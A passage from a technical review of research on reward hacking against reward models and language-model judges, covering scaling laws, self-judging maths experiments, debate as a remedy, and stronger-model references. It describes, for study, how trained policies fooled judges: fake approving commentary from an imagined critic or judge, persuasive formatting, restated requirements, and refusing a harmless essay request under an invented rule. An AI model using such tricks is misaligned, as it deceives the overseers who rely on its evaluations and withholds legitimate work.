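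Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty for KL divergence. The penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping the run early. A penalized run looks safer when plotted against training steps, because the policy stops moving sooner. The penalty looks harmful when plotted against the proxy score, because the policy earns a higher proxy score for the same gold score. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

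However, Liu and colleagues found much the same with a language-model judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that scores without reasoning first, and tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. According to their gold-standard judge, the policies hacked the reward in similar ways at every weight.

The curve also gives an estimate of what correcting a reward model could achieve. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stretches and train a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning curve becomes

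gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With k rounds, the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stretches get very short. The prediction also assumes fresh labels from a sound source.

### Decline without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, even though it trains on preferences without a separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For the gold measure, they had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

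Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The size of the decline varied, and with IPO the largest model declined little or not at all. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, which seems to conflict with Gao's result on policy size. But in DPO the policy's probabilities serve as an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model.

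Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the preference data. Suppose the data contain two answers to a question, and each beats the other once. A policy that writes each answer half the time fits these data perfectly, but so does one that always gives some third answer, because the training objective only compares the two. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible outputs, so many policies that favor answers outside the data can fit them equally well.

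Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't show which formula describes it.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a tidy law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, separate two budgets: K, the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M, the number of comparisons that go into training the proxy. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

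√(the smaller of K and ln M)

One model treats the quality of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve. A policy that moves K nats of KL divergence from its starting point can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. Even choosing the best of those 2M responses would raise quality by only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations.

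If every response is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and moving more than about 7 nats can't raise that limit. Using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000) raises the limit by less than 40%, to 5.2 standard deviations at about 13 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, recorded the highest gold score over best-of-n runs with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxies and noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to √(ln M) to tell which fit better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

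The practical advice is to let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. But the formula gives a ceiling on what the data can support, and a particular proxy can do worse. The ceiling levels off, whereas Gao's curves eventually fall below zero. The experiments involved no human preferences or policy training.

### Why the curve may not fit a prompted judge

All these results come from reward models fitted to preference data. A judge that works from a written prompt differs in ways that could change the curve.

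A prompted judge may differ from these reward models most in where its errors lie. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. They trained their proxies on the initial policy's outputs, so KL divergence from that policy also measured distance from the training data. A prompted judge learned from a huge range of text and has no special connection to the initial policy. It might correctly grade an excellent report from a policy 30 nats away and still accept an empty report of a kind the initial policy often writes. KL divergence would then be a poor predictor of when the judge fails.

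The rule from Aouad and colleagues gives no budget for a prompted judge, because nobody trained the judge on M comparisons for the task. A developer can give the judge more guidance by rewriting its prompt, and one added sentence might remove an error that thousands of comparisons would not have fixed.

It also matters whether the scores have limits, as it does for the heavy-tail theorem. Reward models have no maximum score, and Gao's gold curves can fall without limit. If a judge has a maximum score, further changes can't raise the score once every output reaches it, and a gold measure such as the share of correct answers can't go below zero. Any curve for such a judge must therefore flatten somewhere.

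A prompted judge can also read and follow instructions, which opens it to attacks that a reward model might ignore. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so they advised caution about extrapolating from their results. Current policies are far more capable. A policy might also discover an effective trick suddenly. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, this happened only after about 700 training steps, so a smooth curve fitted to the first 600 would not have predicted it.

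This means that a developer can't use α and β from reward-model experiments to calculate a safe number of nats for a prompted judge. It doesn't imply that prompted judges do better or worse than reward models under optimization pressure.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide

If the curve doesn't apply to language-model judges, a developer might try to use a judge's accuracy to predict how well it will hold up under strong optimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward about which of two outputs is better, and warns that accuracy measured on a benchmark may be misleading when the policy's outputs differ from those in the benchmark.

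Some evidence supports using fixed tests to predict how reward models perform under optimization. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict performance in best-of-n sampling. Training results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data withstand optimization equally well.

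A judge whose scores correlate reasonably well with reference scores can still be very poor at picking the best response. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. When it picked the best of four, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have.

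Much of the judge's agreement with the reference came from differences between prompts. If some prompts tend to get good answers and others bad ones, a judge can match the reference well by scoring all answers to the first kind high and all answers to the second kind low. Those scores don't help choose between four answers to the same prompt. Within a single prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

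When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs were very easy, which inflates both shares. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed token budget, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each response separately. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

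Landesberg repeated the test on 500 prompts with five judges:

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation ranks these judges correctly, which fits the finding from *RewardBench 2*. It is less misleading for choosing a judge than for predicting how much that judge will help.

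Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that judges can be useful when selection is light. They had two judges choose among up to 40 responses to medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the choices. The average gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. But best-of-40 is only about 2.7 nats by the formula, and Gao and colleagues extended their best-of-n test to 10 nats.

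A judge that agrees less often with stronger models can still train better policies. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answer true or false on each criterion with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed less often with a panel of stronger models in all four settings, but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties. GRPO gets no training signal from eight outputs with the same score, even if every verdict is correct. Most of the gains were small, and with a weaker judge, ratings produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

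Accuracy can also fail to predict how long a judge remains useful. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing to imitate a larger gold model, which had learned from Reddit votes. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained against the judges that answered at once reached the better peak in seven of eight matched settings.

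Among the 4-billion-parameter judges, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained against it peaked at a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained against the 60% judge was at 542 at that step. The more accurate judge therefore led to a higher peak but a worse final policy. The fixed test alone gave no reason to expect either the decline or the crossover.

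The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less secure because they differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model also answers without reasoning, so it may share errors with the non-reasoning judges and overrate the policies optimized against them. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different reference model, but the result was inconclusive overall.

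## Judges tested on problems with known answers

### Why mathematics is the cleanest test

An answer key is the cleanest gold measure, and mathematics problems usually come with one. An experimenter can audit a judge by hiding the key from both the judge and the policy, basing the reward only on the judge's verdict, and then using a program to compare the final answers with the key. If the judge's pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, the judge must be making more mistakes in the policy's favour. However, the key covers only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by a faulty argument counts as right.

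### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran this audit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was both the main policy and the judge. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and graded them without a reference answer. DPO training then favoured accepted answers over rejected answers to the same problem.

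Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy to about 21% by making it reply in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off. This left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept.

On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

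Since one model both wrote and graded the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge. To check this, Zhou had the untrained model grade answers from before and after training, on a smaller set of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average, no more elaborate, and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

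Zhou also repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and everything else the same. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then moved by less than one percentage point, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training algorithm.

However, accuracy rose by only about three points even with this perfect reward. The policy had little chance to get better at the task in such a short run without reasoning, and the doubters' argument most strongly predicts reward hacking when real improvement is this unlikely. Zhou's main result is therefore weaker evidence about policies that can do the task.

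### How the gap depends on accuracy

Zhou splits the gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy into two parts:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, 79.1% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of those and rejected 3.6% of the right ones (its false-negative rate). The gap between the share of answers it accepted and the share that were right was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. After training the gap was 0.74, so more than two-thirds of it existed before any optimization.

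Zhou concludes that the gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. This is true by definition, because no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. How close the gap comes to the limit is more informative:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
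| Qwen3-8B, maths without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

Zhou reads this as showing that accurate policies give a judge few chances to err. That explains the small gap, but it could make the judge seem more reliable than it was. In the single run with reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the gap would grow if the same policy were given harder problems and got more of them wrong.

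### Other judges accept the same wrong answers

A second judge might catch what the first one misses. Zhou had judges from other model families and of larger sizes grade the Qwen3-4B policy's answers. None of these judges were used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
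| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

These figures come from the run with the mildest effect. Across three runs, the panel of three judges accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Llama resisted the new errors best, but it also began to reject more right answers, which accounts for about half of the decline in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

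Requiring all three judges to agree helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But if half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the others, the panel accepts 26% of wrong answers. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 51%.

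Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, no voting rule that counts each acceptance in the answer's favour can screen out the most plausible wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover a panel in which one member checks answers some other way.

When the panel's verdict became the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. A policy trained to satisfy three judges at once apparently learns to make errors that convince judges in general.

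### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's grading prompt already told the judge to solve each problem independently. A stricter version told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject any answer it was uncertain about. With that version, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's solution throughout. Hiding the solution until the judge had finished worked equally well. On the full test set, that judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after training, and 97% of right ones.

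A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which sets a limit of 7%. Its false-positive rate under the stricter prompt was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently as instructed. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that seeing the solution biases the judge towards its conclusion.

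Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. Zhou limited the ordinary judge to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. In later runs, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answer had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. A judge with more tokens for reasoning might catch some of these errors without committing to an answer first.

Zhou also used the judge that solves problems blind as the reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but accuracy stayed flat.

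With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, ordinary training raised the pass rate from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs and didn't raise it in the other two. Even a judge with exploitable errors may therefore survive a short run by luck. A Qwen3-4B judge that solved the problems before judging accepted about 0.5% of the Gemma policy's wrong answers.

Zhou is the study's only author. No policy had more than 14 billion parameters, and each training round had at most 96 updates. Several results, including the fall to 1.2%, are based on 128 problems.

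### A stronger policy against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes an experiment with more capable models, harder problems and a policy that was free to reason. The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy began slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

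The judge graded each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. This averaged out much of the judge's randomness, so the policy gained mainly from the judge's consistent errors.

To track the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts carry no information:

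MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, while FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.29, even though it accepts more right answers than before.

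When the policy trained against the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 72.6% and then declined. Training against the judge improved the policy's mathematics at first, but the policy then learned to fool the judge. The judge failed two of the survival criteria because quality declined late in training and discrimination didn't hold.

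The policy relied mainly on a crude trick. It inserted commentary into its solutions, written as though the judge or an opposing reviewer had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's prompt had told it to ignore persuasive language. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

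One solution from late in training shows how this worked. In the problem, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 2⁷, or 128, because any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile. Its solution assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. For each set of k older letters that could remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704. The policy's solution also described a critic who finds no flaws and a judge who finds the logic clean. The real judge restated the argument, called it sound and accepted it.

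This is stronger evidence for the doubters than Zhou's result, because the policy could have kept improving by solving more problems correctly. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the answer key was the reward. But the judge was a small model, and the experiment can't show how long a leading model would have remained reliable.

Kenton and colleagues also found a likely reason why the policy learns to hack the judge rather than solve the problems. Rewards from the answer key rose much more on the training problems than on held-out ones, while rewards from the judge rose by similar amounts on both. A way of convincing the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific, so the policy may need relatively few examples to learn how to convince the judge.

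In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win. But with the judge alone, the policy still ended up hacking.

### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was debate, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. The policy, acting as solver, writes a solution, a critic writes a short argument against it, and the judge reads both before deciding. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favour the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The same model learns both roles at once, but after training, developers would use it only as a solver.

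In earlier work on whether debate helps the judge, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, and the judge became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the solver's own work would stay correct during training.

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
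|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

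With a critic, accuracy levelled off after the peak instead of declining, and the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer. This is the more useful result because, on tasks without an answer key, developers can't tell when to stop.

Debate may have looked more robust partly because it optimized the solver more slowly. To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so each debate step probably moved the solver much less than a step against the judge alone. But debate also reached a higher peak. When they matched earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver about 40%, which suggests that training had settled. Plotting the results against KL divergence would have made the comparison fairer.

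### Where debate needs help

Debate worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The critic had itself learned to exploit the judge by persuading it that correct answers were wrong.

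The 150-word limit may be too short for the critic to explain a subtle error. It also didn't make the critic honest. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded anything. It sometimes pointed to steps the solver had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare its intended role to a committed defence lawyer's, and admit that its use of bold type and capital letters fell short of that role.

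Debate helped a weaker judge too, but only when the solver could reply to the critique. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. With a single critique and no reply, the critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Adding the solver's reply brought the weaker judge's accuracy close to the normal judge's with a single critique. The reply made no difference to the normal judge's accuracy.

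A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still fail to persuade the judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for steering the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned more easily to classify solutions as right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

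Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training the debaters. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's general ability didn't predict where it helped. However, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), their forum post on the same project, reports gains only for judges above a minimum capability. If both findings hold, debate should most help a judge that can follow a good criticism but would not have thought of it.

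Two simpler remedies failed. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The policy hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. They also had the policy write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

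Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize from these results that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Their experiments agree with this, but they only used judges weaker than the trained policy, so the hypothesis remains a prediction for judges as strong as the policy or stronger.

### Whether knowing the answer protects a judge

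Judges can fail under strong optimization even on problems they can solve themselves. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of its problems but accepted about 90% of the wrong answers. Flash Lite could solve 66% and still lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that judges that could solve about 60% of the problems ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer.

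A judge may fail under optimization even when it is given the right answer. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes finding this by accident while training Qwen3-4B on factual questions for other research. GPT-4o was the judge, and its prompt included the reference answer. After about 400 steps, the policy's judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

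At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the responses on a sample of 150 questions, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer. Of the responses it accepted, 85% didn't contain the reference answer. The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' responses in a similar style without changing the answers, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points.

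Only one of Su's 16 runs went wrong like this. Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a short one that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. This fits Zhou's finding. A judge is much harder to fool when it has to base its verdict on a comparison with an answer the policy can't influence.

A judge given a reference solution depends on that solution being correct. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested this by giving judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions. The judges' marks were off by an average of about 4% to 12% of the available marks when they had a correct solution or none, and by 29% to 60% when they had a false one. Some correct answers then received almost no marks. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the problem isn't limited to small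 models.

A judge that commits to its own answer will sometimes grade against a wrong one, and training can make the problem worse. If a judge solves 66% of problems and always makes the same mistakes on the other 34%, it will reject the right answers to those problems and reward only its own wrong ones. A policy that learns to always give the judge's answer will pass on every problem but be right on only 66% of them.

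The judge would accept all of this policy's wrong answers. Zhou's limit on false positives wouldn't help, because it depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong, which is zero here. Zhou acknowledges that the protection weakens if the policy and judge tend to make the same errors, and in this case training would create those shared errors.

Wrong answers that pass still can't make up more than 34% of the total, which limits the damage. For a judge that solves 93% of problems, the limit is 7%. The judge could also solve each problem several times, so that the right answer earns the highest average reward whenever it is the judge's most common answer, even if the judge often gets the problem wrong.

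Committing first therefore protects a judge that is at least as good at the task as the policy, but a weaker judge would tend to keep the policy near the judge's own level. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, that level might have been about 66%, while the policy trained against the ordinary judge reached 72.6% before declining.

### Tasks without a single right answer

The remedy weakens in programming, where a judge can't simply match two answers because two correct programs may look nothing alike. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter policy write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then picked the one the judge rated highest for each problem. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. This was best-of-n selection with no training, and the formula gives an upper limit of 1.8 nats for best-of-16.

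When the policy judged its own programs, selection widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of programs that worked rose from 27% to 29%. The table shows the gap when the judge scored the programs directly and when it first committed to its own solution.

| Judge | Gap when scoring directly | Gap when committing first |
|---|---|---|
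| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the judge with 8 billion parameters, but far less than in arithmetic, and a judge with 14 billion did no better. This is probably partly because the judge still had to read the policy's program and decide whether it would work.

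Some parts of an open-ended task have answers that a judge can commit to before it reads a response. In the council example, a judge could read the minutes, write down when the bridge closes, what the work costs and whether there will be a bus, and then check the summary against those facts. The vague summary would fail because it gives "a set schedule" instead of "March to June". But a judge can't write down in advance everything that would make a summary helpful, and there may be many good ways to write one.

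Zhou suggests, as future work, that judges could commit to a rubric instead. Rubric judges already have their criteria before they see an output, yet Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy could still exploit one. A criterion such as "states the cost" requires the output to give a cost but doesn't specify the correct figure. Committing to the expected figure would be safer. But if a judge could write down the right conclusion of an original research report beforehand, there would be little need for the policy.

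Debate needs a critic that can find real faults and a judge that can recognise them. It is the more promising of the two remedies for open-ended work because it doesn't require an answer known in advance. So far, Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics, and they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones where no objective answer exists. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose to test it on such tasks by replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training.

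## Judges tested on open-ended tasks, with stronger models as the reference

### How a stronger model replaces the answer key

Several teams have used a stronger judge in place of an answer key, on tasks such as writing essays, giving medical advice and explaining research. A weaker judge supplies the reward during training. At regular intervals, the experimenter has the current policy answer a set of test prompts, and both judges evaluate the responses. The stronger judge, called the reference, provides the gold measure.

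The change in the gap between the training judge's score and the reference score is more informative than the gap's size, because the training judge may simply be more generous. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. It therefore can't make the reference score fall while the training judge's score rises. When that happens, either the policy has learned to exploit the training judge or the reference has become less accurate as the outputs changed.

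A falling score from the reference model is evidence that the judge has failed. A rising score is weaker evidence that the judge has survived, because it may only mean that both models miss the same flaws.

### Judges that score without reasoning

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as their reference. It scored about 164,000 example responses, which they used to train judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and it later scored the policies. The judges therefore learned to predict the scores that the experiment treated as correct. The policies started as three small chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on general user requests for up to 1,200 steps.

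Four of the judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave scores without reasoning first. Most policies trained against them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 on the test prompts. But according to the reference, all the policies ended in severe reward hacking, even with the largest judge. With larger judges, the reference score generally peaked higher and declined later.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the 14-billion-parameter judge clearer criteria. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each request, and they included these rubrics both when they trained the judge and when they used it as a reward. The judge then agreed with the reference more often, but the policies hacked it in much the same way.

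### A trick that also worked on the reference

Liu and colleagues trained other judges to reproduce the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Policies trained against the distilled judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also received nearly the maximum score from them, but this time the reference score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

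When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to deceive both the training judge and the reference. The reference's scores showed a net gain and no late decline, which on their own would have suggested that these judges had survived. In the example they describe in most detail, the policy refused a harmless request for an essay about good habits, invented a usage rule that forbade the request, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected.

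The reference model's prompt already included an instruction to give very low marks to any response written to manipulate the score. In a judgment reproduced in the paper, gpt-oss-120b treats the invented rule as real, finds no adversarial content and gives a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, another developer's benchmark, in which a judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy that refused the essay scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, and policies trained from the other two chat models did less well.

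Another policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. It learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's. The policy scored this high on the hard prompts even though Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer to them first, so that instruction offers little protection when the verdict doesn't depend on matching the judge's answer.

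### Why the reference missed it

The table compares several of the judges. Agreement with the reference is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Falls |
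| 4B, reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | Rises |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the reference almost equally often, yet the policies trained against them ended up very different. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the reference's reasoning to be effective. But if the policy is deceiving the reference, a judge that is effective by this measure may share the reference's weaknesses. The reference can often catch the errors that a policy exploits in an undistilled judge, but it is more likely to make the same errors as a distilled one.

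This doesn't explain why the same trick also worked on GPT-4.1, since nobody trained the judge to imitate GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share some weaknesses. But Zhou found in mathematics that errors can also carry over between model families, so a reference from another family reduces the risk of shared errors but can't eliminate it.

Anyone reading the output would easily notice that the policy had refused to write the essay, and even a simple count of refusals would have shown that something was wrong. An experimenter who relies on a stronger model should therefore at least read a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, although subtler faults need a proper human evaluation.

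The trick's late appearance is also a problem. Liu and colleagues infer from the sudden acceleration that the policies found an effective strategy only after enough exploration, so a run that ended at step 600 might have made the judge look safe. A developer can't rule out a similar discovery soon after any successful run ends.

### A panel as the reference for rubric judges

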